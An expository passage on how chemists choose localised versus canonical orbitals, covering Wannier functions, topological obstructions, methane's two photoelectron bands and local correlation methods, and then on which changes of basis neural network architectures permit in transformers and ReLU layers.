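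Pipek–Mezey does the same with one matrix for each atom. *Beyond the Dailey-Townes model* (2024) writes the charge shares as the diagonal entries of these matrices, and the matrices add up to the identity. In the two-site example, X is the right-hand site's matrix minus the left-hand site's, so the same angle is best for both criteria. Edmiston–Ruedenberg does not reduce to a few matrices, which helps explain why it takes so much computation.

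Engineers had already met this problem in signal processing. When several microphones record several people talking, each recording is a mixture of voices. One way to separate the voices is to calculate several matrices of statistics from the recordings and look for a rotation that makes them all nearly diagonal. This is a form of independent component analysis. *Computation of Maximally Localized Wannier Functions using a simultaneous diagonalization algorithm* (Gygi, Fattebert and Schwegler, 2003) uses an algorithm of this kind, due to Cardoso and Souloumiac, to localise electrons in molecules and solids. The algorithm takes two orbitals at a time, rotates them by the best angle, and cycles through the pairs until the score stops improving. The best angle comes from a formula, because the score for any pair is a constant plus terms in cos 4θ and sin 4θ, such as 1 − cos 4θ in the two-site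 example.

### What a criterion has to bring in

If the occupied orbitals are given only as abstract vectors, chemists can calculate only their inner products. These form the identity matrix, which stays the same under every rotation, so they give no reason to choose one basis over another. A criterion therefore needs other information. Foster–Boys uses positions, Edmiston–Ruedenberg uses the distances between electrons, Pipek–Mezey and Knizia's method use a division of the molecule into atoms, and natural bond orbitals use a catalogue of Lewis structures.

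Canonical orbitals are also chosen by a criterion, which is that they diagonalise the Fock operator. Each has a definite orbital energy, whereas a localised orbital is concentrated in one region of the molecule. Marzari and colleagues see "a priori, no reason to choose one over another" among the localisation criteria. They judge how useful a scheme is for chemical intuition by how well it matches a particular view of bonding.

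The chemist also decides which orbitals to rotate. Foster–Boys can mix σ with π orbitals only if the chemist includes both. De Sousa and Sayfutyarova (2026), in *Orbital choice in constructing model Hamiltonians*, applied it to only the π orbitals of benzene, both occupied and empty, and obtained one orbital on each carbon. Their wavefunctions, like CASSCF ones, allow this mixing of occupied and empty orbitals. They then fitted a simple model with two main parameters, U for the repulsion between two electrons on one carbon and t for the movement of electrons between neighbouring carbons. Foster–Boys and Pipek–Mezey gave almost identical values, with U at 3.66 and 3.67 electronvolts and t at 3.15 for both. Changing how they chose the space had a much larger effect. When they constructed the six-orbital space from atomic p orbitals instead of picking out canonical π orbitals, U rose to 4.02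 and t to 4.65, although the plotted orbitals looked nearly the same.

### Wannier functions in crystals

In a crystal, the counterparts of canonical orbitals are Bloch functions. Each is a wave that runs through the whole crystal, multiplied by a pattern that repeats in every unit cell. Two labels identify it, a band number n and a wave vector k, which gives the wave's direction and wavelength. In 1937 Gregory Wannier showed how to add up the Bloch functions of a band to get functions localised around individual cells:

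w_R(r) = V/(2π)³ ∫ e^(−ik·R) ψ_k(r) dk

Here V is the volume of a unit cell, R is the position of the cell where the function is located, and the integral runs over all distinct wave vectors. The functions for different cells differ only in position.

The choice of orbitals is much freer in a crystal than in a molecule, because one can rotate the occupied bands among themselves separately at every k. Even with a single band, one can multiply each Bloch function by a phase that depends on k. This leaves the Bloch functions essentially unchanged but alters the shape of the Wannier functions, which are compact only if the mixture varies smoothly with k.

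Silicon has four occupied valence bands, and maximally localised Wannier functions place one electron pair on each of the four bonds per cell. In gallium arsenide, the four functions are similar but shifted towards the arsenic. Marzari and colleagues also localised gallium arsenide's lowest band separately from the other three, and got one function that is mostly an arsenic s orbital and three that are mostly arsenic p orbitals. So crystals also allow a choice between bond-like hybrids and separate s and p orbitals.

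Marzari and Vanderbilt's criterion of 1997 is the Foster–Boys criterion for the Wannier functions of one cell. Its score, the spread Ω, splits into two parts, and the reason is easiest to follow in a molecule. For an occupied orbital i, the average of x² equals the sum of |⟨k|x|i⟩|² over a complete set of orbitals k, occupied and empty. Subtracting the square of the average position removes the term with k = i. Adding up the rest for all occupied orbitals and all three directions gives

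Ω = Σᵢ Σ_(k empty) |⟨k|r|i⟩|² + Σᵢ Σ_(j occupied, j ≠ i) |⟨j|r|i⟩|²

The first sum is the invariant part, Ω_I. It measures how strongly multiplication by position carries the occupied space into the empty one. It depends only on the two spaces, so rotating the occupied orbitals does not change it. The second sum is over the squared off-diagonal entries of X, Y and Z, and localisation minimises it. In the two-site example it is 2 cos²(2θ), which falls from 2 to 0 as θ goes from 0° to 45°. At 45° only Ω_I remains, and it equals the combined variance of the two site orbitals.

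How compact the best orbitals can be is therefore a property of the state. No choice of basis can reduce the total spread below Ω_I, and the smallest value of the second sum also depends only on the occupied space. Marzari and colleagues note that Ω_I is usually the larger part. It also has a physical meaning. An insulator has an energy gap between its occupied and empty states, and *The Insulating State of Matter* (2010) shows that the spread diverges if the gap closes and the material becomes a metal. These results do not show that the Foster–Boys orbitals are the true ones, because "compact" here means compact by one particular measure.

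### Ties

A molecule has finitely many occupied orbitals, so some rotation always achieves the best score, but other rotations may achieve it too. For benzene, the Foster–Boys and Edmiston–Ruedenberg criteria have two equally good solutions, which correspond to the two Kekulé structures, with the double bonds in alternate positions. The symmetry of the ring exchanges the two solutions, so any criterion that respects this symmetry gives them the same score.

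The three π orbitals are a more extreme case. Knizia found two equally good solutions with the fourth power of the charges, but a continuous range of them with the square. A simplified benzene, with one p orbital on each carbon, is enough to derive this. The localised π orbitals are three copies of one shape, 120° apart around the ring. On a carbon at an angle δ from the orbital's centre, the amplitude is proportional to 1 + 2 cos δ, and one can slide all three centres around the ring together. Two positions show the difference:

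| Centre of the orbital | Electrons on the six carbons, in order around the ring | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a carbon | 1.000, 0.444, 0, 0.111, 0, 0.444 | 1.407 | 1.078 |
| In the middle of a bond | 0.829, 0.829, 0.111, 0.060, 0.060, 0.111 | 1.407 | 0.946 |

The first row agrees with the weights that Knizia calculated for real benzene. The sum of squares is the same at the positions in the table and at every position between them. Summing over six evenly spaced carbons cancels any variation that repeats fewer than six times around the ring, and the variations in the squared charges repeat at most four times. The fourth powers include a variation that repeats six times, which doesn't cancel, so using them selects orbitals centred on carbons, either the first, third and fifth or the second, fourth and sixth.

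Knizia prefers the fourth power because it gives discrete solutions, and reports that the two exponents give practically the same orbitals in non-aromatic molecules. But the discreteness comes from the exponent, which doesn't change the symmetry of the wavefunction. With the square, the bond-centred orbitals, which look more like classical π bonds, score exactly as well as the carbon-centred ones. I think this tie is more informative because it reflects that benzene's π electrons have no preferred location around the ring.

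In crystals, the program can also get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one, which is different from a tie between equally good solutions. Cancès, Levitt and colleagues (2016), in *Robust determination of maximally-localized Wannier functions*, traced these false solutions to starting guesses with vortex-like jumps as k varies. In their tests, they removed the false solutions by first constructing a continuous starting point. Damle and Lin (2018), in *Disentanglement via Entanglement*, avoid the search. The density matrix links each point of an insulator mainly to nearby points, so each of its columns is already a localised function. Their method selects the most representative columns and makes them orthogonal in one step.

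### Crystals with no localised basis

For some crystals, even a perfect search would fail because no compact Wannier functions exist. Such functions require a basis for the occupied space at every wave vector k that varies smoothly with k. The range of wave vectors is periodic, so the basis must also match where opposite edges meet. *Exponential localization of Wannier functions in insulators* (Brouder, Panati and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difficulty with a Möbius strip, which has a line attached to every point of a circle, with a half-twist around the circle. A non-zero vector that varies continuously from line to line returns to its starting point reversed, so it doesn't match the vector already there. Any continuous choice that does match must be zero somewhere, and a zero vector cannot serve as a basis.

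In a two-dimensional crystal, an integer called the Chern number measures the twist:

C = (1/2πi) ∫ Tr( P [∂₁P, ∂₂P] ) dk₁ dk₂

P is the projector onto the occupied states at each k, ∂₁P and ∂₂P are its rates of change in the two directions of k, and the square brackets mean the difference between the products taken in the two orders. Like Ω_I, the Chern number depends only on the occupied space, so rotating the bands cannot change it. Brouder and colleagues proved that Wannier functions with exponentially decaying tails exist if and only if all the Chern numbers are zero (a three-dimensional crystal has three). They are zero in ordinary insulators, because the contributions from k and −k cancel if the equations for the electrons keep the same form when time runs backwards.

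Insulators without this time-reversal symmetry can have a non-zero Chern number. These are called Chern insulators, and they conduct current along their width when a voltage acts along their length. *Optimal decay of Wannier functions in Chern and Quantum Hall insulators* (Monaco, Panati and colleagues, 2016) proves that either exponentially localised functions exist or the average squared distance is infinite for every choice of functions. In two dimensions, the best achievable tails fall off roughly as the inverse square of the distance, which is just too slow for a finite spread. The invariant part Ω_I remains finite because P still varies smoothly with k, so the divergence comes entirely from the part that localisation is supposed to reduce. A computer samples only finitely many values of k and can still produce a set of functions, but Monaco and colleagues expect the calculation to become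 unstable as the sampling gets finer.

*Algebraic localization of Wannier functions implies Chern triviality in non-periodic insulators* (2021) proves that, even in insulators without a repeating lattice, a generalised Chern number must be zero if there is a localised basis whose tails decay at least slightly faster than a finite spread requires.

Z₂ insulators have time-reversal symmetry, so their Chern numbers are zero, and the theorem of Brouder and colleagues, which allows for electron spin, guarantees that they have exponentially localised Wannier functions. Damle and Lin, however, also count them among the materials without such functions. *Topological and geometrical aspects of band theory* (2020) describes a weaker obstruction that resolves the conflict, in which localised functions exist but no set of them respects a given symmetry. In a Z₂ insulator, that symmetry is time reversal.

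## Where the choice of orbitals matters in chemistry

Unlike a Chern insulator, a molecule always has localised orbitals, and rotating the occupied orbitals into them leaves the Slater determinant unchanged. The choice of orbitals can still matter. Methane's spectrum seems to fit the canonical orbitals better, and some approximate theories give different energies for different sets of orbitals.

### Two bands from four equal bonds

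In photoelectron spectroscopy, light of a known energy knocks electrons out of a molecule. Subtracting an electron's kinetic energy from the energy of the light gives its ionisation energy, the energy needed to remove it. Methane has four equivalent localised orbitals, one for each C–H bond, and each holds a pair of electrons. Rioux points out in *A Molecular Orbital Approach to Bonding in Methane* that this picture appears to predict a single ionisation energy for the valence electrons, but the measured spectrum has two bands.

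OpenMOPAC's *methane jmol* lists the lower band at 13.6 electronvolts (eV), a value from a 1970 book by Turner and colleagues. Nandi, Plésiat and colleagues measured the higher band with 100 eV photons in *Photoelectron diffraction in methane probed via vibrationally resolved inner-valence photoionization cross section*. The emitted electrons had about 75.5 to 77.5 eV of kinetic energy, so the band lies between about 22.5 and 24.5 eV, or roughly 23 eV. It consists of peaks about 0.27 eV apart, because the ion can vibrate with different amounts of energy.

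The canonical orbitals match this pattern directly. Methane has one s-like valence orbital, 2a₁, and three p-like orbitals of equal energy, 1t₂. In 1934 Tjalling Koopmans showed that, in Hartree–Fock theory, the energy needed to remove an electron from a canonical orbital is minus the orbital's energy, provided that the other electrons keep their orbitals. In reality those orbitals adjust, which makes the ion more stable than this approximation implies. Hartree–Fock theory also neglects electron correlation, the way electrons avoid one another from moment to moment, and the two errors usually have opposite signs. For water, the theorem predicts valence ionisation energies of 13.8, 15.9, 19.5 and 36.7 eV, and the measured values are 12.6, 14.7, 18.5 and 32.2 eV. For nitrogen, N₂, it predicts the first two ionisations in the wrong order.

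The theorem favours canonical orbitals for a mathematical reason. Let hᵢ be the determinant that remains after removing an electron from orbital i, with the other orbitals frozen. The energies and couplings of these "hole" states are

⟨hᵢ|H|hⱼ⟩ = E δᵢⱼ − Fᵢⱼ

Here H is the operator for the total energy, E is the energy of the neutral molecule, δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and F is the Fock matrix. Canonical orbitals make F diagonal, so each hole state has a definite energy in this approximation. Localised orbitals leave couplings between the hole states, and ignoring these couplings produces the false prediction of one band.

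### The four-by-four calculation

Let h₁ to h₄ be the states of the ion with the hole in each of the four C–H bonds. Measure energies from the neutral molecule, and write α for the energy of a hole in one bond and β for the coupling between holes in two different bonds. Because the bonds are equivalent, only these two numbers appear:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | α | β | β | β |
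| h₂ | β | α | β | β |
| h₃ | β | β | α | β |
| h₄ | β | β | β | α |

Applying this matrix to the equal combination (1, 1, 1, 1) multiplies it by α + 3β. Applying it to (1, 1, −1, −1) gives α + β − β − β = α − β in the first place, and the other entries follow the same pattern. The four solutions have the same signs as Pauling's hybrids:

| Combination of hole states | Energy | Value |
|---|---|---|
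| ½ (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄) | α + 3β | 23.0 eV |
| ½ (h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) | α − β | 13.6 eV |
| ½ (h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄) | α − β | 13.6 eV |
| ½ (h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄) | α − β | 13.6 eV |

The two bands differ by 4β = 9.4 eV, so β is 2.35 eV and α is 15.95 eV. No band appears at α, which is the average of the four energies. Both bands are broad, but their exact placement has little effect on the fit. Moving the lower one to 14 eV would reduce β only to 2.25 eV.

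*Valence Bond Theory*, a review, makes the same argument and lists the claim that methane disproves localised bonds among the myths about the theory. The electron can leave from any of methane's four bonds, so the ion's states must be combinations of all four possibilities. In water, the electron can leave from either of the two "rabbit ear" lone pairs, and the sum and difference of these two possibilities likewise give two ionisation energies.

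Two parameters can always fit two energies, so methane alone doesn't test the model. Larger molecules can, because they have more levels than parameters. *Photoelectron spectra of inner valence shells. Part 1* reports that simple Hückel expressions, which also use a site energy and a coupling, accurately describe the spacing of the inner s-type levels in most of the saturated hydrocarbons it examined. The sites there are carbon 2s orbitals instead of C–H bonds, but the expressions' success still supports treating levels that spread over the molecule as arising from coupled local orbitals.

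### A hole in one bond

In methane's ion, one orbital is only half full, so rotation is no longer free, and a hole in one bond is a different state from a hole in a canonical orbital. If some process suddenly created a hole in bond 1, the probability of finding it there after a time t would be

P(t) = 5/8 + (3/8) cos(4βt/ħ)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. With the fitted β and fixed nuclei, P falls to ¼ after 0.22 femtoseconds, when the hole is equally likely to be in any of the four bonds, and returns to 1 after 0.44 femtoseconds. A hole in a canonical orbital would stay as it was.

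The nuclei respond more slowly. In *Few-femtosecond electronic and structural rearrangements of CH4+ driven by the Jahn-Teller effect*, Zinchenko, Ardana-Lamas and colleagues (2023) ionised methane with a short laser pulse and followed the ion with X-ray pulses. Its electrons settled into the lowest of the three states within 5 femtoseconds, while a scissoring motion of the hydrogens distorted its tetrahedral shape. This is the Jahn–Teller effect, in which a molecule with several states of equal energy distorts, giving the states different energies.

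The four-by-four matrix can describe this too. The scissoring leaves the four bonds equivalent, but two of the six couplings become β₁ and the other four become β₂. The three equal energies α − β then split into one at α + β₁ − 2β₂ and two at α − β₁.

Collisions also reveal the shapes associated with the two bands. Ali, Granados and colleagues (2019), in *Triple differential cross sections for electron-impact ionization of methane at intermediate energy*, fired 250 eV electrons at methane and measured the directions of both outgoing electrons. For 1t₂, the peak in the angular distribution of the ejected electrons split in two as the scattering angle increased, as it does for atomic p orbitals. The distribution for 2a₁ had a single peak, as expected for an s-like orbital.

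*Valence Bond Theory* rejects the claim, made by some chemists, that such experiments prove the electrons occupied canonical orbitals before the collision. The four-by-four calculation starts from localised bonds and predicts the same shapes, because the equal combination of the four hole states is s-like and the other three combinations are p-like.

However, an ionisation experiment does single out certain orbitals, called Dyson orbitals. A Dyson orbital is the overlap between the wavefunctions of the molecule and the ion, which leaves a function of the removed electron's coordinates. Because Dyson orbitals depend on the states before and after ionisation, the neutral molecule's determinant is not enough to specify them. In Koopmans' approximation, they are the canonical orbitals. Ali and colleagues use Dyson orbitals in one of their two models.

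### Energies that depend on the orbitals

Rotation can also change a calculated energy when the theory is approximate. Density functional theory calculates the repulsion between electrons from the total density, which includes each electron's repulsion with itself. The exact theory cancels this self-repulsion, but common approximations cancel only part of it. In 1981 John Perdew and Alex Zunger proposed subtracting the remaining error one orbital at a time:

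E_PZ = E_approx − Σᵢ (J[nᵢ] + E_xc[nᵢ])

Here nᵢ is the density of one occupied spin orbital, J is its repulsion with itself, and E_xc is the approximate exchange and correlation energy, which should cancel J for a single electron. A rotation leaves the total density unchanged but changes the individual nᵢ, so it generally changes E_PZ.

The two-site example shows how much J can change. Suppose two electrons repel each other with energy U when they are on the same site and not at all when they are on different sites. An orbital with shares q and 1 − q has J = ½U[q² + (1 − q)²], so the total for the two orbitals is ½U times the Pipek–Mezey sum. This total rises from ½U for the spread-out pair to U for the localised pair. For n orbitals spread evenly over n sites, the total is ½U for any n, whereas for localised orbitals it is ½nU. Changes in E_xc offset part of this difference but generally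 not all of it.

Users of the Perdew–Zunger method therefore usually let the program rotate the orbitals until the energy is lowest, which tends to make them compact. In Hartree–Fock theory, the exchange energy cancels each orbital's self-repulsion exactly, so this problem doesn't arise. An exact density functional would need no correction either.

### Leaving out distant pairs

Coupled-cluster theory adds electron correlation to a Hartree–Fock determinant Φ. Its wavefunction is e^T Φ, where T moves electrons from occupied orbitals to empty ones, and numbers called amplitudes give the strength of each move. Thiede, Aldossary and colleagues (2026) note in *Coupled Cluster con MōLe* that rotating the occupied orbitals among themselves, and the empty ones among themselves, leaves all observables unchanged. The computation required for CCSD, the version with single and double moves, grows with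 the sixth power of the size of the molecule.

Local correlation methods reduce the amount of computation by ignoring pairs of electrons that are far apart. Thiede and colleagues explain that when two closed-shell molecules are very far apart, every amplitude that involves localised orbitals of both molecules vanishes. A chain of 100 localised orbitals in a row has 4,950 pairs of different orbitals, but only 485 of those pairs are five places apart or less. Canonical orbitals generally spread along the whole chain, so pairs of them can't be dropped on the basis of distance.

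When a program leaves out some orbital pairs, the energy depends on both the cut-off and the localisation criterion. This dependence weakens as the cut-off widens to include more pairs, because the complete calculation gives the same energy whichever basis is used.

Even without a cut-off, a formula for one basis can fail in another. MP2, a cheaper theory of correlation, gives the amplitude for moving electrons from orbitals i and j to a and b as

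t = ⟨ij||ab⟩ / (εᵢ + εⱼ − εₐ − ε_b)

The numerator measures how strongly repulsion between the electrons drives the move, and each ε is an orbital energy. This formula assumes that the Fock matrix is diagonal. With localised orbitals, the matrix has off-diagonal entries that link the amplitudes, so the program has to solve for all the amplitudes together. Using the formula with only the diagonal entries would ignore these links, the same kind of mistake that predicts a single band for methane.

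Many calculations save time by leaving the inner-shell electrons out of the correlation treatment. Mixing inner-shell and valence orbitals beforehand would change which electrons the program leaves out, and therefore the calculated energy, so chemists have a practical reason to keep the two groups separate.

### When one determinant is not enough

Each occupied spin orbital in a single determinant holds exactly one electron, so the occupations give no reason to prefer one set of orbitals to another. In a more accurate wavefunction, the average occupations lie between 0 and 1 and usually differ. The natural orbitals, which diagonalise the density matrix, are then unique except where occupations are equal. Other orbitals can still describe the same wavefunction, but the wavefunction now determines a preferred basis. That basis usually respects the molecule's symmetry, so its orbitals may not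 resemble individual bonds.

Cyclobutadiene, C₄H₄, shows what happens when a single determinant fails. In a square ring, two of its four π electrons fill the lowest π orbital and the other two share a pair of orbitals with equal energy. Choose these as u, on the first and third carbons, and v, on the second and fourth. In the simplest description of the ground state, the two electrons have opposite spins and their spatial wavefunction is

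[u(1)v(2) + v(1)u(2)] / √2

Now rotate the orbitals to c = (u + v)/√2 and d = (u − v)/√2. The same wavefunction becomes

[c(1)c(2) − d(1)d(2)] / √2

In one basis, each orbital has one electron, while in the other, both electrons are in c or both are in d. Either way, the four spin orbitals hold half an electron each on average, which no single determinant can reproduce. According to *Valence Bond Theory*, Craig showed in the early 1950s that molecular orbital theory with one determinant wrongly predicts a triplet ground state for cyclobutadiene, with two electrons having parallel spins. Early valence-bond theory predicted the correct ground state but gave cyclobutadiene more resonance energy than benzene, because it omitted ionic structures. Both theories needed extra terms in the wavefunction that rotating the orbitals could not supply.

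In modern valence-bond calculations, minimising the energy does select the orbitals, though sometimes only weakly. *Reassessing the Composition of Hybrid Orbitals in Contemporary VB Calculations* compares three versions of such a calculation for methane. The most restricted version couples the electrons of each bond into a pair and keeps different pairs orthogonal, which gives carbon hybrids with a ratio of p to s character of nearly 3, as in sp³. Lifting both restrictions reduces the ratio to less than 0.6, far from the sp³ value, but lowers the energy by only 2.6 kilocalories per mole. The three versions recover between 74% and 79% of the correlation energy in the corresponding CASSCF calculation.

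### Learning from localised orbitals

Thiede and colleagues developed MōLe (Molecular Orbital Learning), a neural network that predicts coupled-cluster amplitudes from Hartree–Fock orbitals. A program first localises the occupied orbitals with Knizia's method and the empty ones in a similar way. The network represents each orbital as a graph of the molecule, with the orbital's coefficients attached to the atoms. Its layers pass information between nearby atoms and between orbitals, and the network then predicts the difference between the MP2 and CCSD amplitudes.

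The researchers trained the model on 80% of QM7, a set of 7,165 small organic molecules, and tested it on the rest. The full model's average energy error was 0.12 millihartree, or less than 0.1 kilocalories per mole. To find out whether localisation helped, they trained a smaller version on each kind of orbital. The error was 0.27 with canonical orbitals and 0.16 with localised ones, about 40% lower. They give no unit for these two errors, but the percentage difference doesn't depend on it.

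Both versions addressed the same physical problem. Given the rotation between the orbital sets, one can convert the amplitudes of one set exactly into those of the other. Localisation makes many of these amplitudes close to zero and associates the rest with particular parts of a molecule. This may help the network apply what it learns about a bond in one molecule to similar bonds in others.

The network's design also favours localised orbitals, because atoms exchange information directly only within a cut-off distance and the attention layers do not connect orbitals on separate fragments. The comparison covers one data set and one small model, so it shows only that localised orbitals suit this network. A network built for canonical orbitals might narrow the gap.

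### Physics, approximation and ease of use

Some differences between the results from two sets of orbitals would remain in an exact calculation. In methane's ion, for example, a hole in one bond moves and a hole in a canonical orbital does not, because these are physically different states. Other differences come from an approximation. An exact density functional would remove the orbital dependence of the Perdew–Zunger energy, and including every pair would do the same for local correlation methods.

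Both sets of orbitals contain the information needed for the same exact answer, so MōLe's error is lower with localised orbitals because they are easier to use. Ease of use also affects the accuracy a chemist can reach in practice. With a fixed amount of computer time, a chemist may be able to run a coupled-cluster calculation on a large molecule only by localising the orbitals and dropping distant pairs. The result can be more accurate than that of a less computationally demanding theory that keeps every pair.

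## Which changes of basis a neural network permits

Rotating the occupied orbitals of a molecule leaves the determinant unchanged, so nothing else has to change. In a neural network, later layers take the activations as input, so rotating them changes the output unless later weights undo the rotation. A researcher can always describe activations in another basis, but the network permits the change only if a network of the same design, with different weights, could have the new coordinates as its activations and still give the same output for every input. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that anything that differs between two such networks is a property of their parameters, not of the function they compute.

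### Linear layers

Without nonlinear functions, any invertible change of basis is possible. A network with two linear layers computes W₂W₁x, and its activation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix M,

W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)

so a network with the weights MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹ has the activation MW₁x and the same output. M does not have to be a rotation. The activation (3, 4) and the weights (1, 2) give the output 11. If M doubles the first coordinate, the activation becomes (6, 4), the weights become (0.5, 2), and the output is still 11. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, conclude that a single coordinate in a linear network could represent any feature at all.

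### The residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer comes close to this. We can rotate the stream by Q if we replace every matrix W that writes to it, including the token embedding, with QW, and every matrix W that reads from it with WQᵀ. Each bias b written to the stream becomes Qb. The additions still work if every layer uses the same Q, because Qx + Qy = Q(x + y).

Transformers normalise the stream before each read, however, and this restricts the choice of matrix. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its d coordinates:

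RMSNorm(x) = x / √[(x₁² + … + x_d²)/d]

A rotation preserves a vector's length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number before and after the rotation, and RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x). Most other matrices stretch some vectors more than others, so the divisor changes by a factor that depends on the vector. *DOTResize* (2025) avoids this problem by splitting a general matrix into a rotation and a triangular factor. Only the rotation passes through the normalisation, and the triangular factor is merged into the next weights.

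In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which breaks the symmetry. Suppose the scales are 2 and 1. Normalising (3, 4) gives (0.85, 1.13), and scaling gives (1.70, 1.13), a vector of length 2.04. In the rotated basis from the first section, the same activation is (5, 0), which becomes (1.41, 0) and then (2.83, 0). The two results have different lengths, so no rotation turns one into the other. Multiplying the scales into the next weight matrix before rotating restores the symmetry. A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional stream then has about 8.4 million angles that can be chosen freely. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) points out that this fix doesn't work for diffusion transformers, which generate images, because they compute new scales while running.

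The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm treats that direction differently from all others. It turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1) and (5, 0) into (1, −1), but the rotation that takes (3, 4) to (5, 0) takes (−1, 1) to (0.2, 1.4). *SliceGPT* (2024) shows how to convert such a network to RMSNorm. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the subtraction can be built into the neighbouring weights. If everything written to the stream has a mean of zero, so does the stream, and LayerNorm has nothing to subtract. The special direction therefore comes from the way the network is built, since another design computes the same function without it.

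### Attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token's stream. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. The head then averages the values, weighted by attention, and an output matrix writes the result to the stream.

Attention depends on queries and keys only through their inner products, so one can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the inverse of its transpose without changing the result. The output matrix can likewise undo any invertible change to the values. Anthropic therefore describes a head by two combined matrices that don't depend on these choices, one for where the head attends and one for what it reads and writes. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites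 a proof that, for almost all weights, the only exact symmetries are these changes and reorderings of the heads, which rules out mixing two heads.

This matters to researchers who compare directions by their angles. The queries (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles. Multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every key by 10 turns these queries into (10, 2) and (20, −1), which are only 14° apart, yet the network computes the same function. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between queries, or between keys, are not properties of the model's function. This objection doesn't apply to the residual stream, where the permitted changes preserve angles. Training may favour some of the equivalent versions of the network, though we can't tell from the output which one it produced. Bento and Seabra (2026) note in *GaugeQuant* that weight decay, a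 common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, is the same for all rotated versions but not for stretched ones.

Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, narrows the choice of basis. It divides the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The inner product then depends on the distance between the tokens. A change of basis must commute with all these rotations, so it cannot mix pairs that turn at different rates, and within a pair it can only rotate and rescale. If each pair is written as a complex number, the permitted changes multiply it by any non-zero complex number. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the freedom from 16,384 adjustable numbers to 128. Tran and colleagues prove that no other changes are possible for queries and keys. The encoding doesn't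 act on the values, so it doesn't restrict their choice of basis.

Some models also normalise queries and keys and multiply them by learned scales. *WUSH-KV* (2026) shows that in general each pair can then only stay as it is or change sign.

### Neurons

Layers of neurons permit far less. Rotate the vector (1, −1) by 45° and apply a ReLU either before or after:

| Order of operations | Intermediate result | Final result |
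|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then rotation | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Rotation, then ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

No other matrix in the next layer can restore the original activations either, as a second vector shows. The ReLU turns (0, −1) into (0, 0), but if the rotation comes first, the result is (0.71, 0). The next layer would therefore have to turn (0.71, 0) into (0, 0) and (1.41, 0) into (1, 0). No matrix does both, because the second input is twice the first.

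*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes of basis a network permits. They are the invertible matrices A for which there is a matrix B such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x, where σ is the function applied to each neuron. The next layer can then undo B, so that the network still computes the same function.

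| Function σ | Permitted matrices A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, x | any invertible matrix | A |
| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | reordering | A |
| ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling | A |
| Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a fixed slope other than 1 | reordering and positive rescaling | A |
| Gaussian, e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) | reordering and changes of sign | A without its minus signs |
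| Power, xᵈ with d of at least 2 | reordering and rescaling by any non-zero number | A with each entry raised to the power d |

Tripling the input of a ReLU triples its output, so the next layer can undo the change by dividing by 3. With squaring, the factor can also be negative. Multiplying the input by −3 multiplies the output by 9, so the next layer can divide by 9. With a sigmoid, the next layer can't undo either change by dividing, because neither one multiplies the output by a constant.

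Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse: for the ReLU, any finite set of rays that every permitted matrix maps to itself must lie along the neuron axes. The symmetries therefore single out these axes, though this doesn't necessarily make them readable to a person.

Many current language models use gated layers, which apply SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, to one vector and multiply the result by a second vector, coordinate by coordinate. Bento and Seabra point out that neither step commutes with rotations. The outgoing weights can still compensate for rescaling a coordinate of the second vector, but not of the first, because SiLU(3x) is not 3 SiLU(x).

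These symmetries hold for every input, but a trained network can have more freedom on the inputs it actually receives. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) identifies several sources of this freedom, including ReLU neurons that fire on the same examples. If two neurons fire on exactly the same examples, one can add a positive multiple of the first neuron's input to the second's and have the next layer subtract it. The output stays the same on all the examples, but it may change on a new input that switches on only one of the neurons.

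### Rotating a trained network

Algebraically, later layers cannot undo a rotation exactly, but they might learn to work around it. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 passes through the data. Accuracy fell much less when the matrix only reordered and rescaled the neurons than when it was a random rotation.

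Brown and colleagues extended the test to a whole network of the same type, which had an accuracy of 92%. They rotated the first layer's pre-activations (the vectors before the ReLU), froze that layer and retrained all later ones, then repeated this with the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not recover the accuracy, and the error grew with depth. The error was similar to that of a network whose early layers had untrained, random weights. Rotating just one layer also raised the error significantly, especially deep in the network.

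The learned weights therefore suit the directions on which the ReLUs act. But a second experiment in the same paper suggests that other sets of neurons could have done the same job. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and matched their neurons to give the highest total covariance. If training always led to the same neurons, the average correlation between matched neurons would approach 1. It stayed far below that and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except at the smallest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two random ones.

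Separately trained networks can agree more than this suggests. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and rescaling in between. Accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. An unrestricted linear connection lost almost no accuracy, which implies that much of the information the networks share lies along different directions in each. Brown and colleagues also increased the agreement between two networks' neurons considerably by giving both networks the same frozen early layers.

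### Compression and quantisation

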